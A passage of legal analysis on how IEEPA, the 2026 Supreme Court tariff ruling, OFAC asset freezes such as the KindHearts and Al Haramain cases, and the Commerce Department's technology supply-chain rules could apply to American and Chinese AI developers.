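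Lawyers on both sides of an AI case could use Roberts's phrase about domestic actors. The government would say that an American developer with a customer in Paris is engaged in foreign commerce, so the president may control the developer. The developer would answer that the president may control only that commerce, not its contract with a hospital in Ohio. The developer's reading fits the statute better, because section 1702 gives power over particular property and transactions, not over a type of company. But the phrase is only a description, and Roberts declined to set out the "metes and bounds" of the power to regulate imports because the case did not require it.

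The government had also relied on earlier rulings. *Yoshida*, which upheld President Nixon's import surcharge in 1975, interpreted the same words in the older Trading with the Enemy Act. Roberts replied that a single, expressly limited opinion from a specialised court did not give the words a settled meaning that Congress could have adopted in 1977. *Dames & Moore*, the Iranian assets case, did not support the government either, because it did not interpret "regulate" and held that IEEPA did not authorise the suspension of Americans' claims. Roberts listed in a footnote the 1981 Court's warnings that its decision was narrow.

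That footnote makes it even harder to use *Dames & Moore* to defend an AI measure that IEEPA's wording does not cover. The justices did not question the half of *Dames & Moore* that upheld orders about frozen foreign property.

### How the major questions doctrine works

The major questions doctrine requires clear authorisation from Congress for vast claims of power. It matters when a law's general words could cover such a power but Congress probably did not mean them to. In 2023 the Court used it to stop President Biden from cancelling $430 billion of student debt under a power to "waive or modify" loan rules. A year earlier it had blocked a vaccine mandate that was based on a workplace safety law and covered 84 million people.

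Roberts, writing for only three justices on this point, thought the tariffs were a clear case. No president had used IEEPA for a tariff in almost fifty years, although presidents had often used it for other purposes and imposed tariffs under other laws. The sums were also enormous. The government itself cited projections that the tariffs would reduce the national deficit by $4 trillion, and said related trade deals could be worth $15 trillion. And when Congress lets a president set tariffs, it normally says so and adds limits. One trade law, for example, caps a temporary surcharge at 15 percent and 150 days.

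The government asked for an exception for emergency laws, arguing that Congress writes them for events it cannot foresee. Roberts answered that the Court had rejected that argument in the student debt case. He also quoted Justice Jackson's warning from the steel seizure case that emergency powers "tend to kindle emergencies". An administration defending an AI order would probably make the same request, because Congress did not foresee frontier models in 1977, but at least three justices would refuse it.

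Roberts also rejected a foreign affairs exception to the major questions doctrine, but on narrower grounds. The Constitution gives the peacetime tariff power to Congress alone, as the government admitted, so there was no reason to presume that Congress had handed it over in vague language. He left open what the rule should be for "other powers that implicate foreign affairs". Arnold & Porter's *Supreme Court's Tariffs Ruling Answers Some Major Questions, Leaves Others Open* (2026), a law firm commentary from the day of the ruling, says that challengers can now raise the doctrine against sanctions and export restrictions. They can make that argument, but Roberts did not say the doctrine applies to those measures, and only two other justices joined him on the doctrine.

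Gorsuch went further in a separate opinion. He suggested relaxing the doctrine only where the Constitution gives the president his own power over the subject, such as command of the armed forces. He quoted an article by the law professors Curtis Bradley and Jack Goldsmith, who think that IEEPA has no obvious connection to such a power. Kavanaugh quoted the same article to support the other side. On Gorsuch's view, an AI order would not escape the doctrine merely because it dealt with foreigners. The government would have a better argument if a foreign army were using an AI model against American troops.

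### Kavanaugh's dissent

Kavanaugh has long supported the major questions doctrine, but he did not apply it against the tariffs, for two reasons. He thought Congress had authorised them clearly enough, because Nixon had defended his surcharge with the same words a few years before IEEPA. He also thought the doctrine does not belong in foreign affairs, where the Court had never used it.

Kavanaugh based his second point on what Congress normally wants. Congress cannot predict what other countries will do, so it often deliberately gives presidents broad powers over foreign matters. A judge who demands precise wording would then defeat Congress's intention. His main example was a 2004 case about an American captured with the Taliban. Congress had authorised "necessary and appropriate force" after the September 11 attacks without mentioning detention, and the Court still let the government detain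 him. Kavanaugh believed that this case and *Dames & Moore* would almost certainly have come out differently under Roberts's approach. He asked whether the Court would keep using the new approach or apply it only once.

Gorsuch replied that the exception would be too wide. Presidents can describe almost any large problem as a foreign one, and the Court had already applied the doctrine to measures against climate change and a global pandemic. His reply is especially relevant to AI because models, chips and stolen weights all cross borders, so a president could present nearly any rule for American developers as foreign policy.

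### Is the doctrine weaker now?

Kavanaugh concluded that six justices would not apply the doctrine in a foreign affairs case, because Kagan's group does not accept it at all and the dissenters would not use it in that area. This would help a president who wants to act against a foreign AI company.

The vote count could be very different for an order about American companies. The dissenters defended the doctrine in domestic cases, so they could join Roberts, Gorsuch and Barrett to make six votes for applying it if they regarded the order as domestic. They might not, since Kavanaugh treated IEEPA as a foreign affairs statute and said that most foreign policy has effects at home. But one of his reasons for treating tariffs as foreign affairs was that they do not apply to goods made in America, while a licence requirement for American models would apply to American products. In his own dissent,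 Thomas also defended IEEPA partly on the ground that Congress had limited the president's power to foreign commerce.

Ronald Levin, a law professor at Washington University, thinks the ruling weakened the major questions doctrine. In *The Tariff Case and the Major Questions Doctrine*, published in The Regulatory Review, he points out that Kagan reached the same result without the doctrine, and that nothing in Roberts's opinion suggests Roberts needed it. Levin calls Barrett's support for the doctrine "nominal at best" because she wrote that it is just a way of reading words in context, not a special rule that requires Congress to speak more clearly than usual.

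*Major Questions Doctrine, Foreign Affairs, and the New Economic Statecraft*, a June 2026 note in the Harvard Law Review, argues that courts should apply the doctrine more, and stop giving presidents extra deference on foreign affairs, when a president uses a national security law to reshape the domestic economy. Presidents once used IEEPA mainly against foreigners in particular crises, as when President Carter froze Iranian assets or the first President Bush put an embargo on Iraq, whereas the 2025 tariffs were meant to revive American manufacturing. Under the note's test, freezing a Chinese laboratory's bank account is an ordinary use of IEEPA, while licensing American laboratories is a new one.

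Levin is probably right that the doctrine adds little when the statute's wording already decides the case. It could still decide a case about domestic AI, where a court would have to choose between the government's possible reading of "any interest" and a narrower one. Even Barrett's milder version starts from the expectation that Congress makes the biggest policy decisions itself.

### Blocking a foreign developer

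An order that freezes a Chinese laboratory's American property and forbids Americans to deal with the laboratory should survive both lines of reasoning. The statute's verbs include "block" and "prohibit". Jackson, who also wrote separately, concluded from the 1941 and 1977 committee reports that Congress mainly wanted to let presidents freeze and control foreign property. Roberts cited a 1995 ban on dealings with people who threatened the Middle East peace process as an example of how presidents use IEEPA.

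The major questions doctrine would add little difficulty for a freeze on foreign property, because presidents have used the statute to impose such freezes since 1979. A ban on all Chinese AI products would be a much larger step, but embargoes on whole countries also have a long history. The laboratory would do better to rely on another limit, such as the information exemption.

### Banning foreign access to an American model

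If foreign hackers were exploiting an American model, the president might forbid its developer to serve anyone outside the United States. Such an order would fit the wording of section 1702 well, because the section covers exports and a developer with foreign customers is a domestic actor engaged in foreign commerce. Presidents also used IEEPA for years to keep export controls in force, which is a helpful precedent.

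The developer's best argument would be the ban's economic impact. Losing every foreign customer could cost a large AI company tens of billions of dollars, and Roberts's list of earlier major questions cases included a dispute over evictions with nearly $50 billion at stake. The developer could also adapt Kagan's objection that IEEPA tariffs would let presidents avoid the limits in the ordinary tariff laws, arguing that the president was avoiding the 2018 export control law in the same way.

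Neither argument seems strong enough. The statute describes a ban on exports, so the government would not need an ambitious reading of "regulate". The export control law also has no equivalent of the tariff laws' rate caps and time limits. A court would probably uphold the ban, especially if it covered only certain countries or suspicious accounts.

### Licensing all frontier training

Suppose an order bars anyone in the United States from training a model with more than a certain amount of computing power without a licence from the Commerce Department. The government would start with an advantage it lacked in the tariff case, because the statute mentions licences. Section 1702 lets the president act "by means of instructions, licenses, or otherwise".

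But the president may require a licence only for something the statute covers. An American company that trains a model on its own machines in Texas is not importing, exporting or selling anything to a foreigner. The government would have to argue that the company's foreign shareholders have an interest in the machines. Kagan and the justices who joined her could reject that argument through ordinary interpretation, since she described the statute's verbs as controls on foreign commerce.

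If the wording did not settle the case, some of the justices would turn to the major questions doctrine. Gorsuch and Kavanaugh largely agree on four clues that help show whether Congress gave clear authorisation, although they disagreed about how the clues applied to tariffs. For a training licence, the clues would point mostly against the government:

- *Is the president finding a new power in an old law?* Yes. Earlier technology orders under IEEPA dealt with foreign suppliers, foreign customers and foreign access to data, not with Americans' research at home.
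- *How have earlier administrations read the law?* President Biden's 2023 AI order used IEEPA for rules about foreign cloud customers. To get reports from American developers, it used a different law, the Defense Production Act.
- *Does the subject match the official's usual work?* National security does, which helps the president. Deciding how Americans may conduct computer research is further from the usual work of a sanctions programme.
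- *Is the wording obscure?* Section 1702 is the centre of the statute, which also helps the president, but Gorsuch would not accept general words such as "regulate" and "use" as clear authorisation for so large a power.

Kavanaugh added that judges are more sceptical if Congress has repeatedly refused to pass the measure itself. A president who ordered licensing after Congress had voted down a licensing bill would therefore be in a worse position, much like President Truman when he seized the steel mills, and the order would probably fail.

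A more carefully drafted order might control the chips instead. Many advanced AI chips come from Taiwan, and the Court left open how far the power to regulate imports extends. The president could let a company import chips only if it promised to ask permission before any very large training run. Kagan's opinion gives some support for limits on the quantity and quality of imports. But this condition would govern how an American company used its own machines long after they had entered the country, and a court could easily see it as the same domestic licence in another form. It would also not cover the chips that American companies already have.

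A licence requirement would be much safer legally if it covered only foreign customers who rent American machines to train models. The customer's contract provides the foreign interest that the Act requires, and the earlier orders on cloud customers are a precedent.

### Charging a fee or taking a revenue share

In August 2025 the chip companies Nvidia and AMD agreed to pay the US government 15 percent of their revenue from certain sales to China in return for export licences. A president might want a similar arrangement for AI, letting a developer serve customers in the Gulf only if it gave the government a share of the revenue.

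That arrangement would almost certainly be unlawful under IEEPA now, because six justices agreed that the statute's powers do not include raising revenue. The government would argue that a president who can ban a sale can also allow it for a price. Kavanaugh made this argument about tariffs, complaining that the ruling lets a president block every import from China but not charge one dollar on any of them. Roberts answered that a tax differs from a ban "in kind, not degree". A share of foreign sales might also break the constitutional rule against taxing exports, if a court treated access to a model as an exported article. Congress could not fix that problem with a new law.

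Whether IEEPA allows a modest licence fee is less certain. Kavanaugh noted that the law mentions licences and that businesses may have to pay for them. In 1976 the Court allowed President Ford to charge licence fees on imported oil under a trade law. Roberts said that case was different because the trade law let the president take whatever action he "deems necessary" and referred to duties in a neighbouring passage. Arnold & Porter advises challengers to look closely at any fee based on a general power to "regulate". A fee that covered only the cost of handling applications would have the best chance of being upheld, since its purpose would not be to raise revenue.

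The ruling does not prevent the president from attaching other conditions to a licence. A developer might have to test its model, keep usage logs or close certain accounts before it could serve foreign customers. These conditions control foreign commerce and raise no money. The ruling does not prevent fines for breaking the rules either, because Congress authorised them separately in section 1705.

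A developer that paid an unlawful fee might get its money back. The government collected more than $200 billion from importers before it lost the case, and The Regulatory Review reports that the ruling led to an extensive refund programme. A developer that switched off its model for a year under an unlawful order would have no payment to reclaim, even if its customers had moved to a competitor.

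## Can the government freeze an American company while it investigates?

Yes, IEEPA has let OFAC do this since 2001, even while officials are still deciding whether to designate the company. Two federal courts later ruled that OFAC had violated the Constitution by freezing American charities' property without a warrant, but neither ordered the property released. An AI developer whose property was frozen this way could go out of business before a court ruled the freeze unlawful.

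### What Congress added in 2001

The USA PATRIOT Act added the words "block during the pendency of an investigation" to section 1702. The statute sets no time limit for the investigation and no minimum level of suspicion for OFAC to begin one. Blocking still requires a declared emergency and a foreign interest in the property.

A freeze during an investigation has the same immediate effects as a designation. Suppose OFAC froze an American AI developer the day before payday. The company's bank could not release the wages, and engineers who kept working unpaid would risk providing a forbidden service. The landlord could not take rent from the frozen account. The cloud provider would have to stop renting the company computing power and hold on to its files, because files are also property. Lawyers could advise the company, but OFAC would control whether the company could pay them from its own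 money. OFAC could permit any of these dealings by licence, but the company would have to apply for one unless OFAC had issued a general licence covering them along with the freeze.

### KindHearts

In 2002, after the government had shut down several Muslim charities, Khaled Smaili founded KindHearts, a charity in Toledo, Ohio. KindHearts asked the Treasury for guidance and adopted the department's voluntary guidelines for charities. On 19 February 2006, OFAC froze everything KindHearts owned, including about $1 million in bank accounts, while it investigated the charity for possible support of Hamas. Federal agents searched the charity's office and Smaili's home the same day and took its records and computers.

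The charity's lawyer objected in April 2006, and OFAC did not reply for more than a year. In May 2007, OFAC announced that it had provisionally decided to designate KindHearts and sent 35 documents as evidence, 20 of which did not mention the charity. KindHearts responded with 28 pages of argument and 1,369 pages of supporting material, but OFAC misplaced them.

KindHearts sued in October 2008. On 18 August 2009, Chief Judge James Carr of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of Ohio ruled for the charity on its main claims in *KindHearts for Charitable Humanitarian Development, Inc. v. Geithner*.

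The Fourth Amendment forbids unreasonable seizures, and a seizure normally requires a warrant based on probable cause. The government argued that a freeze is not a seizure. Carr replied that the government seizes property whenever it meaningfully interferes with the owner's possession of it, even if it takes nothing away. He reasoned that since the Supreme Court had applied the amendment to officers who briefly held a traveller's luggage, it surely covered an indefinite freeze on everything a charity owned. The government also cited older rulings, including *Dames & Moore*, in which the justices upheld freezes without mentioning warrants. Carr pointed out that nobody in those cases had raised the Fourth Amendment, which does not protect foreign governments anyway.

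He also rejected two excuses for acting without a warrant. Courts allow some warrantless searches for "special needs", such as stopping cars at a border or a sobriety checkpoint. But those searches affect everyone who passes and are limited in time and place, whereas OFAC picks a target because it suspects wrongdoing, much as the police do. He found no emergency either, because OFAC had time for a preliminary investigation and so had time to ask a judge for a warrant.

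The freeze also violated the Fifth Amendment's guarantee of due process, because OFAC had not told KindHearts enough for it to defend itself. The government did not claim that all the charity's money went to Hamas, but it had not said which recipients it thought were Hamas fronts.

The charity also had difficulty paying for its defence. OFAC at first refused to release any frozen money for lawyers, and the charity's first lawyer resigned after three months. In June 2008, OFAC adopted a policy that allowed up to $7,000 for each of two lawyers for proceedings before the agency, and the same amount for a trial. OFAC released $27,040 in March 2009, although the lawyers had asked for $46,000. Carr held that the Constitution gives no right to pay lawyers with blocked funds, but that OFAC had acted arbitrarily by not explaining the figure.

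The charity won, but Carr left its money frozen while he gave the government a chance to repair the violation. His 2010 ruling on remedies in the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of Ohio, *KindHearts for Charitable Humanitarian Development, Inc. v. Geithner*, required the government to show that it had reasonable grounds in February 2006 to believe KindHearts met the criteria for designation. He also ordered OFAC to explain its reasons properly.

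The parties settled in January 2012, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Kindhearts for Charitable Humanitarian Development v. Paulsen*. KindHearts agreed to dissolve, and the government agreed to remove the charity from its lists of blocked organisations and pay $330,000 towards the charity's legal costs. OFAC never made the designation final, so KindHearts closed without any official finding that it had supported Hamas.

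### Al Haramain

The Al Haramain Islamic Foundation of Oregon ran a prayer house in Ashland and shared its name and several founders with a much larger Saudi charity. OFAC froze the Oregon charity's property on 19 February 2004 while it investigated, and designated the charity that September. The main dispute was over a donation of more than $150,000 that the Oregon charity had passed to the Saudi one. The Oregon charity said the money was for humanitarian relief in Chechnya, while OFAC believed it had gone to fighters there.

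During the seven-month investigation, OFAC did not explain what it suspected. The only item it specifically requested was a copy of the Koran that the charity had been giving to prisoners, so the charity wrongly guessed that its Korans were part of the problem. In early 2005, the charity asked OFAC to reconsider. It got no answer and sued in August 2007. OFAC designated the charity again in February 2008, this time giving three reasons, only one of which it had disclosed before.

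In *Al Haramain Islamic Foundation v. United States Department of the Treasury*, Judge Graber (2012) wrote for a unanimous Ninth Circuit panel that OFAC should have obtained a warrant and given the charity a timely statement of reasons. OFAC argued that warrants were impractical because it often does not know where a target's property is. Graber answered that if money might disappear, OFAC could freeze it under the emergency exception and then get a warrant for the specific assets.

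The panel upheld the designation because substantial evidence supported two of OFAC's reasons and the charity could not show that OFAC's errors had affected the result. Carr, by contrast, had required the government to prove beyond a reasonable doubt that its failure to explain itself did no harm. The panel sent the warrant violation back to the trial court to decide "what remedy, if any," was available. The government chose in June 2012 not to ask the Supreme Court to review the case, according to the Charity & Security Network.

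Graber limited the ruling to OFAC's original designation of an American organisation and expressly left open whether a warrant is necessary when the president names the target in an executive order. A White House that wanted to avoid going to a judge could therefore name an AI developer in the order itself. The company would reply that the freeze affects its property in the same way whoever orders it. That seems the better argument, because Congress cannot authorise a president to ignore the Fourth Amendment, as Carr noted when the government relied on Justice Jackson's opinion in the steel seizure case.

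### Courts that disagreed

In 2002 and 2005, trial judges in Washington ruled in cases about the Holy Land Foundation and the Islamic American Relief Agency that freezing property is not a seizure. Carr thought the 2002 ruling had confused a seizure with a "taking", in which the government permanently acquires property and owes compensation. Graber gave both rulings little weight because neither judge explained the conclusion. The reasoning in both rulings does look thin, but the Supreme Court has not decided whether a freeze is a seizure.

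Where the company is based could therefore matter a great deal. OpenAI and Anthropic are based in San Francisco, where trial judges must follow *Al Haramain*. A developer in Virginia or Texas could only ask a judge to follow it. Carr's ruling doesn't bind any other court.

Courts have also disagreed about notice. In the Holy Land case, the D.C. Circuit found the notice adequate because the Treasury had given the charity 31 days to respond to new evidence. It did not discuss whether OFAC must also state its reasons. But judges have generally accepted that OFAC need not warn a target before freezing its assets, since the target could use the warning to move its money abroad.

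Ellison argues that before the president bans dealings with a technology company that holds Americans' personal data, due process requires the government to give the company its unclassified reasons and a chance to answer them. He draws partly on a 2014 case about Ralls, a Chinese-owned company that President Obama had ordered to give up wind farm projects near a Navy site in Oregon. The D.C. Circuit held that Ralls should have had the chance to see and rebut the unclassified evidence.

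His argument is convincing for a ban on future business, because a company cannot quickly hide its offices or customers. It is weaker for model weights, which a company could send abroad before a hearing begins, as it could with money in a bank. Weights can also be copied, so the company could send them abroad and still keep the original. A court would probably let the government secure the weights first and explain its reasons soon afterwards.

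### Evidence that only the judge sees

The 2001 law also added section 1702(c), which lets the government show classified evidence to the judge privately, without the company or its lawyers. Graber suggested providing an unclassified summary or letting a lawyer with a security clearance read the documents. She accepted that neither may be possible if the subject itself is secret.

Carr proposed a fuller procedure in 2010. He would first meet government lawyers privately to work out what KindHearts needed to know. The government would then declassify or summarise that material. If it could not, the charity's lawyer would get a security clearance, read the documents without revealing them to the client, and respond in a closed hearing.

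Even a short summary could help an AI company a great deal. If OFAC said it suspected that an employee was copying weights for a foreign government, the company could search its access logs and perhaps find the person, or show that nobody had downloaded the files. A lawyer who could not tell the engineers what to look for would be much less useful. The government would have a stronger case for withholding the summary if it might warn the suspect.

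### Getting off the list

A designated company can ask OFAC to remove it under 31 CFR 501.807. It may argue that OFAC got the facts wrong or that circumstances have changed, and it may offer remedies such as a reorganisation or the resignation of a director. It can request a meeting, which OFAC may refuse. OFAC must answer in writing, but the regulation sets no deadline, and Al Haramain waited about three years for an answer. KindHearts, which was under investigation but not designated, was invited to write to OFAC's director.

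A large company that can offer concessions may do better. OFAC removed the Russian aluminium producer Rusal from its sanctions list in January 2019, nine months after designating it, once the businessman Oleg Deripaska had given up control of its parent company. An AI developer could offer to buy out a suspect investor or let outside auditors monitor its foreign accounts. Such concessions would help much less if officials objected to what the developer's model could do, because OFAC has no established way of judging whether a model has become safe.

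### American political groups

In September 2025 President Trump signed an order calling antifa, a loose anti-fascist movement, a "domestic terrorist organization". No American statute provides for that designation, and the order froze no property. Three days later, Trump told the Treasury in a memorandum to help identify and disrupt the funding of domestic terrorism and political violence.

That November, the State Department used IEEPA to sanction four groups in Germany, Italy and Greece that it described as antifa. It did so under the terrorism order that OFAC had used against KindHearts. That order also covers people who support a sanctioned group, so if OFAC suspected an American organisation of sending money to one of the four, it could freeze the organisation's accounts while it investigated.

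Supporters can argue that political violence, like other violence, has foreign backers, and that money could disappear while prosecutors prepared a case. Americans may still hold and express the same opinions as the European groups, as long as they do not fund or assist those groups. Opponents answer that antifa in the United States has no central leadership or membership list, so officials could allege a connection to almost any left-wing group. A freeze would shut the group down and scare off its donors long before anyone tested the allegation.

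Opponents are right to worry about OFAC freezing property before it investigates, since KindHearts lost its staff and income without a final decision. But under the statute, OFAC would need evidence of a real foreign interest in the American group's property, and shared slogans would not be enough. In the western states, it would normally need a warrant too.

### What OFAC would need to freeze an AI developer

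Suppose officials suspect that a foreign intelligence service secretly directs an American AI company. On the reasoning of the two charity cases, OFAC could freeze the company during the investigation if it had:

- an existing order with designation criteria that the company might meet;
- probable cause to believe that the company met them;
- probable cause to believe that a foreigner had an interest in the company's property;
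- a warrant, or an emergency that excused the lack of one.

The danger of the company's model does not by itself satisfy any of these conditions. If an American model shut down part of a hospital network and no foreigner was involved, the company would probably not meet the criteria in any existing order, so OFAC would have nothing to investigate. The president could write new criteria, but they would still have to deal with a foreign threat.

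The foreign-interest condition might be easier to meet than it should be. Carr held that KindHearts met it because its president, Smaili, was a foreign national. If other judges agreed, any American company with a foreign chief executive could meet the condition. But Carr gave the point only two sentences, and his reading is hard to reconcile with Judge Easterbrook's view in the Global Relief case that the condition depends on how a company's assets are controlled and used. A well-funded AI company would contest his reading vigorously.

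### Does danger to the public excuse a warrant?

The government can do so in an emergency, and courts recognise "a risk of danger to police or others" as one. Carr found no such danger in KindHearts's case. An AI company's model might pose such a danger, for example if copies of it were breaking into hospital networks while officials drafted the order.

Even then the government would need probable cause, since an emergency removes only the need for a warrant. It would also have to show that the danger was immediate. Officials who had spent three weeks testing the model would have the same problem OFAC had in Ohio, because they could have sought a warrant during that time. Federal judges can issue warrants by telephone, so an emergency might justify a delay of hours but hardly of weeks.

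The measure would also have to fit the danger. Freezing a bank account does not stop a model that is already running, so a judge would more readily excuse an immediate order to disconnect the servers than a freeze on the company's payroll.

The government might have trouble finding the right kind of warrant. Ordinary search warrants are mainly for evidence and proceeds of crime, and neither IEEPA nor the terrorism order provides for a warrant to freeze a whole organisation. Carr left it to Congress to design one, as it had done for intelligence wiretaps after a 1972 Supreme Court ruling. Graber assumed that OFAC could get a warrant but did not say which procedure it should use.

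### How quickly could a court act?

A judge can act within a day but probably won't lift the whole freeze that quickly. The charity KindHearts won a restraining order on the day it sued. The order stopped OFAC from designating it but did not release its money, and the judge took another ten months to rule on the freeze. In 2020, a judge blocked the app-store ban on TikTok hours before it was due to take effect, but the government had announced that ban in advance, whereas a frozen company can sue only after the damage has started.

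An AI developer would sue sooner than KindHearts, which waited more than two and a half years. The developer's investors could offer to pay for lawyers, and it could show that it was losing customers every hour. But few judges would unfreeze all of its assets at a first hearing if the government gave them classified evidence of a serious danger. The company would have a better chance of getting an early order requiring OFAC to let it pay for wages, security work and legal fees.

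### When a freeze makes the model less safe

That early order could matter to the public as much as to the company. A developer of a dangerous model employs people to protect the weights from theft, watch for misuse and test for faults. A total freeze would stop their pay and might make their work illegal. Outside firms would also have to stop monitoring the company's network. The cloud provider might switch off the hosted model, which could be what the government wanted, but the weights would still be on the provider's disks with fewer people guarding them.

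OFAC told KindHearts that its own documents were blocked property, even when employees held them, and that using them required a licence. If OFAC treated model weights the same way, an engineer who discovered an intruder might need a licence to move the files to a safer machine or destroy a spare copy.

OFAC could prevent most of this by issuing a general licence at the same time as the freeze. The licence would cover wages for security and safety staff, electricity, storage, network monitoring and repairs to the model. When OFAC designated Rusal in April 2018, it issued licences the same day that let other companies wind down their dealings with it. But officials would need to know in advance which people and contracts kept the model secure, and they might not know that about a company they had only begun to investigate.

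If officials mainly want to find out whether a foreign government is using the company, they may not need to freeze it completely. They could block the suspected foreign accounts and use section 1702(a)(2) to demand records of who has used the model and who has accessed the weights, while letting the security staff keep working.

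## What can the technology supply-chain rules do about foreign AI?

The commerce secretary can use these rules to ban AI from China and a few other hostile countries, or to allow it on conditions, without waiting for the president to declare a new emergency. The rules work best against a company that still supplies American users with a product such as a chatbot or an app. They work less well against Chinese models that American companies have already downloaded, and they hardly affect American AI.

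### The 2019 order

President Trump signed Executive Order 13873 on 15 May 2019, and presidents have renewed its emergency every year since. The order's text in the Federal Register (2019) names no company or country. It prohibits people under American jurisdiction from acquiring, importing, installing or using information and communications technology and services (ICTS), but only once the commerce secretary has determined that a transaction meets certain conditions. A foreign country or national must have an interest in the property involved, as IEEPA itself requires. The technology must come from a supplier that a "foreign adversary" owns, controls or can direct. The transaction must also pose at least one of these risks:

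- an undue risk of sabotage to American information technology;
- an undue risk of catastrophic effects on critical infrastructure or the digital economy;
- an unacceptable risk to national security or to the safety of Americans.

The last of these is broad enough to cover almost any dangerous model, so disputes about AI would mostly concern the supplier and the foreign interest.

The secretary of commerce can name a foreign government or private party as a foreign adversary if its conduct has been "significantly adverse" to American security, either over a long period or in serious individual cases. The Department of Commerce's *Securing the Information and Communications Technology and Services Supply Chain* (2021), an interim rule that set up the review procedure, listed China, Cuba, Iran, North Korea, Russia and the Venezuelan politician Nicolás Maduro. To cover a careless laboratory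 in Paris, the secretary would have to add France, or perhaps just the laboratory, to the list. That would require a finding of seriously harmful conduct, and a finding that the laboratory's model was dangerous would not be enough.

### Which suppliers and products count

The Federal Register's *Securing the Information and Communications Technology and Services Supply Chain* (2024) sets out the final rule, which took effect on 4 February 2025 and is part 791 of the Commerce Department's regulations. The rule covers a company that has its headquarters or main place of business in an adversary country, or is incorporated under that country's law. A company that moves abroad may still be covered, because the rule also applies to a company anywhere in the world if people tied to an adversary can decide important matters for it. They might do so through a majority of the votes, a "dominant minority",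 a seat on the board, a special share or a contract.

Suppose a Chinese company holds 30 percent of the votes in a Singapore AI laboratory and hundreds of small investors hold the rest. OFAC's 50 Percent Rule would not treat the laboratory as Chinese-owned, but the ICTS rules probably would.

The department also limited the rules in ways that matter to American laboratories, which employ many researchers from China. An American citizen or permanent resident does not count as an adversary's person just for holding a second passport, and employing Chinese nationals is not enough to bring an American company under review.

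The rule explicitly covers artificial intelligence, along with apps, data hosting and anything integral to critical infrastructure. The 2021 version covered some products only if they involved more than a million people or sales. The department dropped that threshold because a product with few users can still be a serious risk if those users handle sensitive government information. A specialised model that only three power companies use would therefore be covered. It would be covered even if it were free, because the department refused to limit the rule to paid deals.

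### From a referral to a ban

Another agency can refer a supplier to the Commerce Department, or the department can begin on its own. It can demand sworn reports and documents from anyone, and no deadline applies to this stage. The later steps do have time limits:

1. The secretary assesses whether the technology meets the conditions and gives other agencies 21 days to comment.
2. If the secretary still wants to act, the agencies get at least 21 days' notice of a proposed *initial determination*. The secretary then serves it on the supplier, with the unclassified facts behind it.
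3. The supplier has 30 days to answer in up to 50 pages, and can ask for another 30 days. It can dispute the facts or offer changes that would reduce the risk.
4. The secretary seeks the other agencies' agreement to a proposed *final determination*. An agency that does not reply within 14 days counts as agreeing.
5. The secretary bans the technology, allows it, or allows it on conditions. This decision is due within 180 days of step 2, but the secretary can extend that deadline.

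The waiting periods add up to 86 days if everyone uses them in full and nobody gets an extension. That is slow if a model is already helping people attack water utilities. The secretary can depart from the procedure after finding that following it in full would probably cause "unusual and extraordinary harm" to national security, but only as far as needed to prevent that harm. The secretary can also publish confidential information to prevent imminent harm, so officials could warn utilities about a model before finishing the case against it.

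A ban imposed without giving the supplier a chance to respond would be easier to challenge in court. The ordinary procedure gives a company much better notice than OFAC gave the charities whose money it froze, and a judge would probably count that in the government's favour. A short emergency ban followed by the ordinary procedure seems the safest way to use the exception.

### Kaspersky

The department issued its first ban under this procedure on 20 June 2024, against the Russian antivirus company Kaspersky. The Justice Department had referred the company in 2021, so the case took about three years. Antivirus software can read almost every file on a computer and receives constant updates from its maker. Officials feared that the Russian government could order Kaspersky to use that access for spying, or to withhold the updates. Kaspersky offered to let an outside party check its products,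 but the department decided that no such arrangement would remove the risk.

The ban came into force in stages. Kaspersky could not sign up new American customers after 20 July 2024. From 29 September, it could not send updates to existing customers, and other companies could not resell its software or build it into their own products. Customers could legally keep using the software they had, but without updates it would soon have given them poor protection.

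The Commerce Department excluded Kaspersky's training, threat reports and advice from its ban, as long as they were purely informational or educational. An AI ban could use a similar exception to reduce the conflict with IEEPA's information exemption, but it would be harder to write because the same chatbot may explain how a network works and then log in to it.

### Connected vehicles

In January 2025 the department regulated a whole class of products instead. Its connected-vehicle rule applies to passenger cars with Chinese or Russian technology in their self-driving software or in the systems that link them to the outside world. The software bans begin with model year 2027 and the hardware ban with model year 2030. Carmakers under Chinese or Russian control may not sell new connected cars with such systems in the United States, even if they build them there.

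Kaspersky had to stop supplying its software, whereas the vehicle rule requires carmakers such as Ford and Toyota to find out who wrote the code in their cars. Importers and manufacturers must file declarations that they comply, and can ask for permission to do something the rule forbids. The Commerce Department asked for public comments in March 2024 and again that September. It finished the rule within a year of the first request, but gave the industry years to change suppliers.

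The choice between these approaches depends on how many models might be dangerous. If one Chinese laboratory has hidden a back door in its model, banning that laboratory deals with the problem and leaves the rest of the market alone. If any model from China could contain one, customers of a banned laboratory would move to another that might pose the same risk. A rule covering the whole class would prevent that, but it would also block models that nobody had found dangerous, and the government would have to justify restricting the entire class.

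The department does not appear to have taken either approach with AI models. In July 2026 the eCFR's *Information and Communications Technology and Services Regulations* contained technology-specific rules only for connected vehicles. The department asked for comments on a similar rule for drones in January 2025, but withdrew its proposal a year later, after the Federal Communications Commission had restricted new foreign-made drones under a different law. Reuters reported in February 2026 that the administration had also shelved limits on Chinese equipment for American data centres before a meeting between President Trump and President Xi. The secretary may have the legal power to ban a Chinese model but be unable to use that power during trade talks.

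### A Chinese chatbot or app

The easiest case under these rules is a chatbot that a Chinese company runs on its own servers, which is much like Kaspersky's case. The company supplies the service every day, has contracts with its users and must obey Chinese law. Its users may send it confidential documents. A final determination could forbid the company to serve Americans, and the ban would work quickly because the service needs a continuing connection.

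For an app, the secretary can also consider how many people use it, how sensitive their work is, what data it collects, whether it has enabled spying, and whether independent auditors check it. A Chinese coding assistant on defence engineers' laptops would score badly on most of these even if it had few users. Barring the app from connecting to its model would stop it at once, while barring updates, as in the Kaspersky case, would weaken it slowly.

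In both cases the main legal obstacle is the information exemption, which led judges to block similar bans on TikTok in 2020. The 2024 rule cannot remove that obstacle, since a regulation cannot override the statute it is based on. The rule may even help challengers slightly, because the department defines "importation" to include electronic transmission, so a user could argue that a chatbot's replies are imports of information.

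### Chinese weights on American servers

Many American companies use Chinese AI without sending anything to China. The House Homeland Security Committee (2026) and the House select committee on China began investigating this in April 2026. In a report published on 20 November, their Republican chairmen compared Chinese models to the cheap Huawei and ZTE equipment that small American phone companies bought despite official warnings. Congress later had to fund a $5 billion programme to replace that equipment.

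Airbnb told the investigators that it runs customised versions of Qwen, a family of models from the Chinese company Alibaba, on servers in the United States, according to IANS's *US lawmakers warn of dependence on Chinese AI* (2026). One version handles about 80,000 exchanges a day with guests and hosts. The delivery company DoorDash had approved and deployed 25 families of Chinese models on which it spent at least $5,000 each.

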